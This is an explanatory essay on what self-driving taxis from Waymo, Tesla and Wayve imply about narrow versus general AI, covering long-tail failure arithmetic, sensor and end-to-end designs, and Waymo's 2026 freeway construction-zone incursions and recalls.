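# What self-driving cars imply about narrow and general AI in other open-ended work

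## Why driving is used as a test case for general AI

In a self-driving car, a computer does some or all of the driving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remembers hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce at a conference in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself along the autobahn outside Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. By September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

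Driving is a whole job, done in public among strangers, and the long effort to automate it has left a detailed record of crashes, permits and missed predictions. People who disagree about AI more broadly therefore often argue about cars. Some point to self-driving taxis as evidence that a *narrow system*, an AI system built to do one kind of job, can take over work that seemed to call for human judgement. Others point to the decades it took to build them and conclude that most work will have to wait for *general AI* (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), AI with something like the full range of human abilities. The answer affects what people build. If narrow systems are enough, a hospital can automate a good deal of its work without putting a ward under the control of an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions.

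The dispute is about *open-ended tasks*, meaning work whose situations, methods and standards of success nobody can list in advance. The situations in driving are open-ended, but its methods and standards are much less so, which is largely why it is an awkward precedent.

### Supervised cars, driverless cars and the map

The engineering body SAE International maintains the industry's scale for grading automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The only distinction that matters here is whether a person in the car must still be ready to drive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a Level 2 car needs a driver's attention throughout, while a Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and hands back control when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 car needs no human driver as long as it stays within stated conditions.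 A Level 5 car would drive itself without those limits, but nobody sold one as of July 2025.

*Driverless miles* are miles driven with no human in the vehicle responsible for driving it. Supervised miles are a different kind of evidence because the person behind the wheel may have prevented crashes.

A Level 4 car's *operating domain* is the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive. The industry term is "operational design domain" (Newly Possible, *Driving Automation Definitions*). Passengers mostly notice the *geofence*, a boundary on the map outside which the vehicle will not drive itself. Companies can move this boundary, and in October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

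### The long tail

Odd things also happen inside the boundary. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Ed Olson, who runs the driving company May Mobility, likes the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The difficulty is the *long tail*: the very many situations that are each too rare to justify their own engineering programme but together common enough to matter.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a numerical version in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He supposed that a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and that its makers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers will see every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car still meets one surprise per million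 miles, so nobody could tell the two cases apart on the first day of testing. But a billion miles will then yield about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, which is 1% of the kinds that exist. After the engineers fix every one of them, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

Even if engineers perfectly fix each kind the first time they see it, they need about 69 billion miles to halve the rate. (After *m* billion miles the share of kinds still unseen is *e*^(−*m*/100), which reaches one half at *m* = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.) *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the same problem, concludes that fixing faults as they come up cannot handle a long tail. That seems too strong as a universal rule, since it holds for the 100,000 kinds but not for the 100. Koopman also put a question mark beside the suggestion that real roads have the heavier sort of tail.

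Unusual scenes, such as animals or furniture in the road, are rare in Waymo's driving logs. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of logs for them. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers narrowed that to roughly 0.03%. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter about three miles of such scenes. The filters mostly used categories that engineers had already written down, though, so they could easily miss a surprise that nobody had thought of.

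Restricting a car to a geofenced area reduces the number of rare cases it meets but doesn't eliminate them. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that the operating domain has its own long tail, too complex and open for anyone to anticipate every rare case. Ordinary objects can also combine to make a rare case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let them cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

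### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" can describe the job a system does, the conditions it may work in, or the data and models its makers used to build it. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

A Waymo taxi is narrow in both its task, since it only drives, and the conditions it can drive in. A Level 5 car would have the same narrow task without the limit on conditions. A January 2026 draft of the US *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) also separates task from conditions. It defines an automated driving system by its ability to perform the entire driving task, whether or not the system is limited to a particular operating domain.

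Developers can build a system for a narrow job, such as driving, from a *general-purpose model*, which is trained on broad data and can be used for many unrelated tasks. Large language models are one example. Developers call such a model a *foundation model* when they train it once and then adapt it to particular uses. Xu and colleagues describe EMMA, a research system that uses Google's general-purpose Gemini model to detect objects, interpret the road and plan a path. EMMA is also an example of *end-to-end driving*, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions without separately engineered stages in between.

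An insurer could likewise take a general-purpose model and restrict it to sorting claims for burst pipes. That would be *bounded AI*, meaning AI confined by design to a stated job and stated conditions, whatever it was trained on. So someone who says "a narrow system learned to drive" may be right about the system's job and conditions but wrong about its training, and many arguments about cars depend on which of these the speaker means.

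### Two opposite conclusions from the same cars

The argument that narrow AI is enough starts from how hard driving once looked. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a forum discussion, opens with a list of things people might do to a driverless car: box it in, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers to rob it. One of Brooks's readers gave another example. A football rolling into the road means that a child may follow, while a snowball rolling into the road from children building a snowman probably doesn't, and a sixteen-year-old on a first solo drive knows the difference. If coping with all this takes general intelligence, there should be no driverless taxis yet. The argument concludes that since driverless taxis do exist, other jobs that seem to need general intelligence may not need it either.

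In the forum discussion, one person doubted that humans handle hostile driving scenarios especially well. Another observed that a self-driving car only has to make the decisions a human makes in a few seconds, which leaves out most of what a general AI would have to do.

Koopman disputes how much of the driving computers have taken over. Driverless taxis rely on *remote assistance*, human staff who advise a vehicle from a distance when it requests help. Koopman regards the result as a hybrid of computer and human driver, in which people supply the common sense for novel situations. On that view, the taxis show what a narrow system can do with a person on call, which is still a useful precedent for other work, but a more modest one than driving without human help would be.

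Brooks made an early and full case for the opposing view in May 2019. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was then saying that driverless cars would arrive gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks reasoned that any AI with human-level general abilities ought to be able to drive, so driving is a minimum requirement for general AI, and he thought it a very low one. He concluded that if driverless cars are decades away, general AI must be at least as far off.

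Readers repeatedly took Brooks to mean that self-driving cars need general AI, which he repeatedly denied. His claim was that if general AI includes the ability to drive, it cannot arrive before that ability does. This doesn't limit when AI might master other abilities. A system could excel at mathematics without being able to drive, and Brooks's claim would still hold.

Slow progress on self-driving cars supports the claim that *other work needs general AI* only if a long tail of rare situations held driving back, other work has a similar tail, and only broad understanding can handle it. Marcus supports part of this argument in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, where he argues that more complicated domains tend to produce more unanticipated cases. Systems like EMMA are sometimes cited as further support because their designers hope to use a language model's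 knowledge of the world, but a car with general training still has a narrow job. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance attributes the delay to the fact that driving demands far more reliability than machine-learning benchmarks, which reward good average performance. If Vance is right, self-driving cars may have lacked reliability more than breadth.

The date by which driving counts as automated also depends on the conditions under which a car must drive. When Brooks wrote, every trial he knew of on public roads still had a person in the car to supervise it. Seven years later, the taxis run without one. But Brooks meant cars that could go anywhere, and he told a reader who expected early deployments that those would come in limited areas. The forecast of 30 to 50 years looks far too long if geofenced taxis count, but is still unresolved for Level 5.

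### What sets driving apart

If driving is easier than another kind of work, the success of self-driving taxis is weaker evidence that narrow AI is enough for that work. The slow progress of self-driving cars is weaker evidence that the other work needs general AI if driving is the harder of the two.

Driving's most obvious advantage as a test case is its simple controls. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), a proposal from the US road-safety regulator, defines manual driving controls as those for steering and for speed (the accelerator and brake). In passages that a reader posted under Brooks's essay, Alex Kendall of the driving company Wayve reduces the basic decision to left, right, straight or stop, and the roboticist Jeff Schneider says that a car need look only a few seconds ahead to drive well. Much other work runs for hours or days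 before anyone knows whether it succeeded. (Researchers grade AI agents by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the agent completes with a given probability.) The simple controls and short planning time make driving easier, which weakens the argument that narrow AI is enough for other open-ended work. They don't make perception easier, though, and Kendall called perception very hard.

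Driving also has a fixed goal, which is to reach the passenger's destination without hitting anything. In the dataset from Xu and colleagues, the model receives the route as a command to go straight, left or right. A programmer or doctor, by contrast, may spend half the job finding out what the client or patient needs. This difference also counts against generalising from the taxis' success, although the advantage of a fixed goal shrinks in rare situations. Xu and colleagues had experts score three possible paths through each difficult moment from 0 to 10, because several might be reasonable and the best might briefly leave the road.

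Driving also has shared rules, such as lanes, lights and rights of way, that make strangers fairly predictable. Few offices have anything comparable. This again made the task easier for self-driving taxis, though by less than the highway code would suggest, because drivers also have to learn local customs. Koopman's examples include chairs left out to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh left", a turn made ahead of oncoming traffic as the light changes.

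Then there is stopping. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes a Level 4 system as one that can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which in practice often means pulling over. A surgeon halfway through an operation has no such option, so for work of that kind the taxis are a flattering comparison. For paperwork they aren't, because a confused program can usually leave a form unfinished at no great cost. Stopping can also fail when many cars do it together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo taxis stalled and snarled traffic across the city, according to Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

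Driving is harder than most work because it has low *error tolerance*, meaning that people cannot easily notice and undo mistakes before they do harm. John Wentworth, in *Value of the Long Tail*, imagines a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. He guesses that it would have less than a tenth of the value of a fully driverless car, perhaps less than a hundredth, because someone must still sit and watch. strangecosmos, in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, on the resulting gap between demonstration and product. The long wait for driverless cars is therefore poor evidence that general AI is needed for work whose mistakes are easy to fix.

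Wentworth's other example complicates this, because it shows that unusual cases can undo much of the benefit of automation even when the work isn't dangerous. At a mortgage start-up, he and his colleagues found that about 90% of approval conditions could feasibly be automated. But most loans had something odd about them, such as alimony income or a roof under repair, and so still needed a person. This kept the company from giving the instant answers it wanted to offer. It also used up most of the saving, because the person had to understand the whole application before stepping in.

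Regulation is the remaining handicap, and it also weakens the argument that other work needs general AI, because some of the delay in self-driving may be legal. US vehicle standards assume a human driver with a wheel and pedals. A manufacturer can seek an exemption to leave them out of up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The Congressional Research Service found that the regulator had granted one such exemption by July 2025. The rules can explain only part of the delay, however, because most Level 4 deployments complied by keeping the wheel and pedals.

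### Why failure can be better evidence than success

When a harder task demands everything an easier one does, failure on the easier task is strong evidence about the harder one, but success is only weak evidence. A climber who can't get up the local hill won't manage the Eiger, though one who can may still fail there. Brooks's lower bound has this form. If programming or nursing demanded everything that driving does and more, a persistent failure to build self-driving taxis would have been strong evidence that AI couldn't do either job, but success in building them would be only weak evidence that it could.

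The proviso does not hold for every kind of work. Programming requires longer plans and has vaguer goals than driving, but programmers can often find and correct a mistake within hours. Driving demands far more reliability, so a method that is not reliable enough for a car may still be good enough for the first draft of a program, and one that is reliable enough for a car exceeds what much office work requires. Whether self-driving cars are good evidence about another job therefore depends on what limits AI in that job. Success in driving is no reason for confidence if the limit is planning or working out the goal. If the limit is reliability, AI may still be useful where mistakes are easy to correct, despite years of failure in driving.

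## Waymo: driverless taxis inside mapped areas

People who cite driverless taxis as a success for narrow AI usually mean Waymo's. The word "narrow" describes the service better than the software, because Waymo has replaced many small, specialised models with a few large ones and now uses Google's general-purpose models to train and test its driving system.

### From sensors to steering

A Waymo taxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, lidar captures the shape of the surroundings to the millimetre, and cameras add details that shape doesn't show, such as the words on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar tracks speed and works even when heavy rain, fog or dust blocks a camera's view.

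The car also has a detailed map, which Waymo's engineers use as a *prior*, meaning what the system assumes about a road before it has any sensor data. The map already contains the permanent layout, so the onboard computer can focus on whatever is moving or new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Waymo treats it as one more input alongside the sensors, and its software keeps the map up to date.

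Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a fast perception model, the "sensor fusion encoder", that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. The model produces a list of the objects around the car, labels for what they are, and *embeddings*, which are long strings of numbers that carry detail the labels leave out.

A slower component is a *vision-language model*, which handles images and text together. Waymo trained it with Gemini and then fine-tuned it on driving data, for use in scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. A car relying on geometry alone might drive past a burning vehicle if the next lane is clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. The model is too slow to steer and judges space poorly, so it only supplies hints. Waymo's other example is a police officer directing traffic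 by hand at a crash, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled its fleet in November 2026 because cars failed to stay stopped for such signals.

Both models feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Training can use an error in the final path to correct every part of this chain, as in end-to-end driving. But the chain also produces explicit objects and lanes, which a separate validation layer uses to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks any path that violates them or risks a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement non-negotiable, arguing that it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions.

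### The simulator and the critic

The models that Waymo trains first are too large to run in a car. Engineers therefore use *distillation*, in which they train a smaller "student" model that runs in the car to reproduce the behaviour of the large "teacher" model. Waymo also uses distillation for its simulator and its critic, a model that evaluates the driving.

In Waymo's *closed-loop* simulation, the other vehicles react to the taxi. If it brakes for someone cutting across three lanes, the cars behind it respond. Replaying old recordings makes a poor simulator because the other traffic carries on as before, whatever the taxi does. Reactive traffic makes *reinforcement learning* possible, in which the driving model tries an action and the software rewards or penalises it according to the result.

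The critic also reviews real trips. It flags poor driving, including minor faults such as uncomfortable braking, and Waymo generates a better response to each event and trains the driving model on it. Waymo then tests the new version in the simulator, where the critic checks the fix, and releases it only after confirming through its safety framework that there is no unreasonable risk. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers for this work, but its driverless trips now supply far more miles than human drivers do.

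This automates the fault-by-fault repair that looked so slow by Koopman's calculation. Waymo tries to speed it up by inventing unexpected situations before its cars encounter them.

### Broader models, same boundaries

Engineers used to build a separate model for each part of driving, such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars or noticing when a light turned green. Waymo found these models impossible to maintain at scale and moved to a few large ones, which also improve more with extra data and computing power.

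The simulator has gone furthest towards general training. Most companies in the industry train their simulators only on the road data they collect, which limits them to the kinds of situations their cars have already encountered. Waymo instead built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose *world model* from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. A world model generates a scene and predicts how it changes as someone acts in it. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, and Waymo's engineers then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The resulting model can simulate a tornado, a lion or a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, which Waymo's cars are unlikely to record.

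Engineers can ask for a scene in words, rearrange the other vehicles and the traffic lights, or change what the taxi does. For instance, they might test whether a taxi that gave way on a real trip could safely have gone ahead. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would register, so they can use a road in Norway for testing without sending a Waymo there.

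But generating a scene doesn't determine how a car should behave in it. Waymo has showcased a generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. In May 2026, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo's taxis still provide a narrow service, but their training is no longer narrow. Only an older design was trained solely on driving, so the current taxis don't prove that such training is enough. They are better evidence for bounded AI, but the evidence is limited because we can't tell from their success how much of their skill comes from the general training and how much from the driving data.

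### Opening a new city

Waymo starts by mapping an area, which lets it begin validating its system for that area early. Waymo says this lets it carry passengers with nobody at the wheel from the first trip. It also tests the system on closed courses and in simulation. Before opening service there, staff use several kinds of measurement and expert judgement to decide whether the system is ready.

The map and the evidence of safety seem to be the main things that change between cities. The driving software appears to be largely shared, since Rivers understood the November recalls to cover the whole fleet nationwide. If so, the pace of Waymo's city-by-city expansion depends more on how long it takes to show that the shared system is safe in a new place than on how long it takes to build a new one.

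Waymo can also open a city in stages, so a freeway may run through the middle of a city it serves and still lie outside the operating domain. By November 2026 Waymo had allowed its taxis onto freeways in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). In many others, including Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver, it offered rides only on city streets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

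### The size of the service

Sources disagree about how many cities Waymo serves. Compton counted 14 in September 2026. In mid-November, Aguilar Prieto reported 13 operating areas, and a day later Potter reported 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. They probably group cities differently, since the San Francisco Bay Area can count as one place or several.

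At the end of March 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, according to American Bazaar (2026). Recall filings indicate the size of its fleet, because Waymo owns its cars and has recalled most or all of them several times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records a December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles, some of which had stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early. The flood recall in May covered 3,791 vehicles, and the recalls in November covered 4,488, an increase of about 46% from the December figure in under a year. The fleet in March was presumably between the December and May figures, so each car was giving roughly 19 to 23 rides a day.

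Waymo gives its weekly driverless mileage only as "millions" and its total as more than 200 million, about a fifth of the billion miles in Koopman's example. If real roads have the heavier of Koopman's two tails, with 100,000 kinds of surprise, Waymo's cars would have encountered only about 200 of those kinds in 200 million miles.

### Roadworks on the freeway

On that reckoning, the taxis ought to be failing mostly at strange things. In 2026 they failed repeatedly at roadworks.

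On 11 April, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 18 May seven Waymo taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day. It later told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, or both.

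In June Waymo recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be inside one. The company also changed its procedures to identify planned closures beforehand and give more remote assistance to a car that got into one. It began installing the update on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, but did not return to Bay Area freeways until about the end of July, according to Barmann.

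The fix worked until the autumn at best. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. A few days later three taxis drove into lanes that workers had coned off for construction.

Accounts of the November incursions conflict. Rivers dates the three-car incident to 9 November, after the update. A spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Associated Press that three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, the day before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places the DMV's incident on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Either there were two incidents or one of the dates is wrong. If the only incident was on 5 November,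 it is evidence against the June fix but not against the November update.

On 6 November (the date the DMV gives), another taxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways until the company showed that it had corrected the problem. The DMV described the "recurring incursions" as an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The company told ABC News that the recent encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

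On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already fixed the traffic-control problem when it filed. As of 30 November, its only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the taxis off freeways while engineers worked on a proper fix, Rivers reported.

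### Why the fixes kept failing

Waymo's engineers obviously knew about roadworks, but a familiar category can contain many unfamiliar situations. The cars in Phoenix missed signs on a ramp, while cars in the Bay Area drove through gaps in a line of cones, in some cases perhaps because the software was steering away from something else. Anyone who lists "construction zone" as one kind of surprise will expect one fix to deal with it. Koopman's arithmetic depends on how finely we divide surprises into kinds, and engineers may not discover the right division until the cars have failed a few times.

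The arithmetic also takes perfect fixes for granted. Suppose instead that there are only 100 kinds of surprise, but each fix prevents only half of the repeats. After one round of fixes, a car that began with one surprise every million miles would still meet one every two million, and after a second round every four million. The freeway closures look more like this than like an endless supply of new surprises. (Whether the June fix cut the rate at all is hard to say without knowing how many freeway miles the taxis drove before and after it.)

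Shared software makes mistakes cluster. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same wrong turn into the same kind of road closure on one day, but seven taxis running the same software can easily do it. A fleet's miles are therefore less independent as evidence than miles driven by an equal number of people. Shared software also helps with repairs, since one update reaches every car, but if the update misses the cause, every car still has the fault.

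The incursions were still infrequent. "Millions" of miles a week means at least two million, so Waymo would have driven at least 11 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven incidents in that time is at most about one per million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, because most of Waymo's areas had no freeway service. The total of 200 million miles therefore also overstates the fleet's experience of freeways. Even a low rate is hard to accept when the error is driving at speed into a place where people are working on foot.

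Someone who thinks that driving needs general intelligence could reply that a person who understands why the cones are there doesn't have to learn each arrangement separately. This seems a fair explanation of the failures to recognise a closure. It is less convincing for the failures of priority, because a system can identify a hazard and still weigh it wrongly, as with the flooded lanes. The broad knowledge Waymo took from Gemini also didn't prevent the incursions. Perhaps such knowledge doesn't help with roadworks, or perhaps a component too slow to steer can't contribute enough at freeway speed. In its explanation to NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to the driving system as a whole, which fits either possibility.

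Because Waymo's service already operated only under narrow conditions, the company could narrow them further to stop exposing road workers to a fault it had twice failed to fix. It removed freeways from the operating domain in a day and kept carrying passengers on city streets. Learning about planned roadworks in advance applies the same idea on a smaller scale, because a car that avoids a closure doesn't have to interpret it. Advance notice can't help when police slow traffic without warning, and avoiding freeways presumably makes some trips longer.

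## Tesla and Wayve: one learned driver for any road

Waymo expands by mapping and testing one area at a time. Tesla and the British company Wayve have instead tried to build a single neural network that can drive on roads it has never seen, without a detailed map, as a person can in an unfamiliar town. Such a system would still do a narrow job, but without most of the narrow conditions that Waymo's taxis work under.

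### From camera images to steering

End-to-end systems turn raw sensor data into steering commands, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking* explains. Wayve's network processes data from seven or eight cameras plus radar and lidar, or tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Tesla uses cameras alone. The output is much smaller than the input because it only specifies where the car goes and how fast. Between input and output, the network forms its own internal description of the road, and training keeps whatever description leads to better driving.

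The basic training method is imitation. Software shows the network a recorded moment from a human's drive, compares the network's choice with what the human did next, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. Nobody has to label the objects in the recording, so Wayve can use cheap material, including lower-quality video from outside its own fleet, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Tesla can likewise train on recordings from its customers' cars.

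A network that learns by imitating good drivers sees few examples of how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers rarely do it. Suppose the network has a small chance *ε* of drifting at each step, and that after drifting it drives badly for the rest of the trip because its training included nothing similar. Over *T* steps, it will spend about *εT*²/2 of them driving badly (as long as *εT* is small), compared with about *εT* for a driver who slips equally often but recovers at once. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute trip has 6,000 steps, so the network spends about 3,000 times as many steps driving badly as that driver. This is the worst case, but it explains why developers don't rely on recordings alone.

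One remedy is to let the network drive and have a person correct it. Wayve's first demonstration system learned to drive in a day from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections, Ingenia reports. The other is simulation, where the network can drift as often as it likes. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, gives an example in NVIDIA's *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars*: from separate experience of crowds and of snow, a generative model can produce a snowy, crowded street that the car has never encountered. Kendall expects such scenes to help with testing as well as training. (NVIDIA has invested in Wayve.)

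Driving without a map makes it easier for the network to cope with an unfamiliar town, because it loses nothing when it leaves a mapped area. Varied training data also helps. A network that has to imitate drivers in many countries can't get far by memorising one city's junctions, so training favours whatever the places have in common. Wayve found that training on British, American and German data together improved driving in all the regions more than local data alone did, according to Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*.

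Wayve calls its system a "general-purpose AI Driver", meaning that it should work on any road and in any vehicle. The system still only drives, and Wayve describes its training material as driving data, though from more than 70 countries. Waymo's taxis operate within tighter limits, but their training may well be broader than Wayve's because it draws on Gemini and Genie 3.

### Wayve's tests in new places

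When Wayve took its British model to the United States in late 2024, the model had to drive on the other side of the road and handle four-way stops and right turns on red. At first it drove much worse than in Britain. EV Magazine reports that its performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and fortyfold after 500 hours, which Wayve collected over eight weeks. By then the model was driving about as well as in Britain, though Wayve's own release described it as "approaching" that level. Wayve next tested the model in Germany with no German data, and it did three times better than it had at first in the United States.

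These ratios are impressive, but they also imply a large gap. If the fortyfold gain is measured from the first American drives and brought the model level with Britain, the model must have started at about a fortieth of its British performance. The German result was three times as good, or about a thirteenth of British performance, assuming that Wayve used the same measure throughout. So varied training data made a new country much easier, but the car still drove far worse than at home until it had local data. The ratios also don't show how well the car drove in absolute terms. A fortyfold gain could take a car from one human intervention per mile to one every 40 miles, or from one every 1,000 miles to one every 40,000, and only the second would be close to good enough to remove the driver.

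The pattern was similar when the vehicle changed. Performance on a new model of car improved eightfold with 100 hours of data from that car, so the original network's skill had not fully transferred. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, claims its software needed no new data or further training to drive a new Volvo truck on highways and city streets.

Wayve's largest test was a 2025 tour of more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, using one model with no city-specific tuning. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities, where the cars drove for over 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Only 14% of those cities (about 13) were absent from the training data, and another 47% appeared only in sparse data from other companies. The rest of the tour was harder, and by the end Wayve (2026) counted 219 cities from which it had no earlier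 data.

However, a person sat ready to take over throughout, so even a car that needed help every mile could have completed the tour. The number of cities shows how widely Wayve was willing to test, not how well the car drove. To judge its driving, we would need to compare the number of interventions per mile in the 219 new cities with the number in London.

Wayve began carrying the public in London, through Uber, on 3 September 2026. The cars can go anywhere in the city except the airports, but the trial is limited to 15 cars and one year, and a licensed driver stays behind the wheel (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Wayve would need a further permit to remove the driver.

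### Tesla takes out the safety monitors

Tesla has gone further. It began with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system whose users remain responsible for the car. The Tencent journalist 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions by the third quarter of 2026. If Tesla could make the same software reliable enough to drive unsupervised, it would already have a fleet of potential taxis on the road and a large supply of supervised driving to learn from.

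The taxi service started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars in a limited part of Austin, Texas, with safety monitors on board. Some cars began carrying passengers without monitors in early 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). The change took months to spread. On 20 August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, described the whole Austin fleet as apparently running without monitors.

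Driverless mileage then rose quickly. Tesla reported 380,000 miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By the end of September the total was nearly two million. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that this total might include supervised trips, but 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) describes all 10 million as driverless.

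The driverless reading is arithmetically possible. Adding eight million miles between the end of September and 2 December requires an average of about 127,000 miles a day. IT之家 puts the fleet at about 230,400 miles a day by early December, nearly three times its rate six weeks earlier. That is about 177 miles for each of the roughly 1,300 vehicles Kothari reports, which is plausible for a taxi. But the daily figure could also include supervised driving, in which case this calculation is only weak evidence for the driverless reading.

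Some of the growth came from the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, which joined the Austin service on 3 September. Texas then had 420 registered Tesla autonomous vehicles, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. By early December, more than 1,000 Cybercabs were registered. They carry paying passengers only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start in Miami on 10 December.

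In November Tesla also began selling the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving subscription (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*). This is a bigger step than selling another car with FSD, because the Cybercab has no steering wheel. The owner can't take over when the software can't handle a situation, so Tesla can't make the owner responsible for supervising it in the same way.

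All this has happened inside a geofence, which Tesla expands in batches even though its driver is meant to work on any road. Austin's service area was about 272 square miles earlier in 2026, 443 in November and 689 by early December, although enthusiasts found parts of the latest area where they couldn't reliably order a ride. The last expansion added 247 square miles, about as much as Waymo had added across five areas in one week of October. The boundary doesn't prove that the software fails beyond it, because Tesla also needs permission, places to charge and clean the cars, and staff to recover any that get stuck.

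### What the comparison could show

The three companies look like a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody designed but might still separate causes. Waymo says driverless cars need several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and independent checks on the neural network. Tesla and Wayve say enough varied driving data can replace much of this.

If Tesla and Wayve are right, a late starter should catch up fast once its network is good enough, because adding each new city takes little extra work. The network should also have learned most of what it needs from supervised driving. Waymo would expect an end-to-end fleet to look good while it is small, then show dangerous faults as driverless miles accumulate, especially where cameras work poorly.

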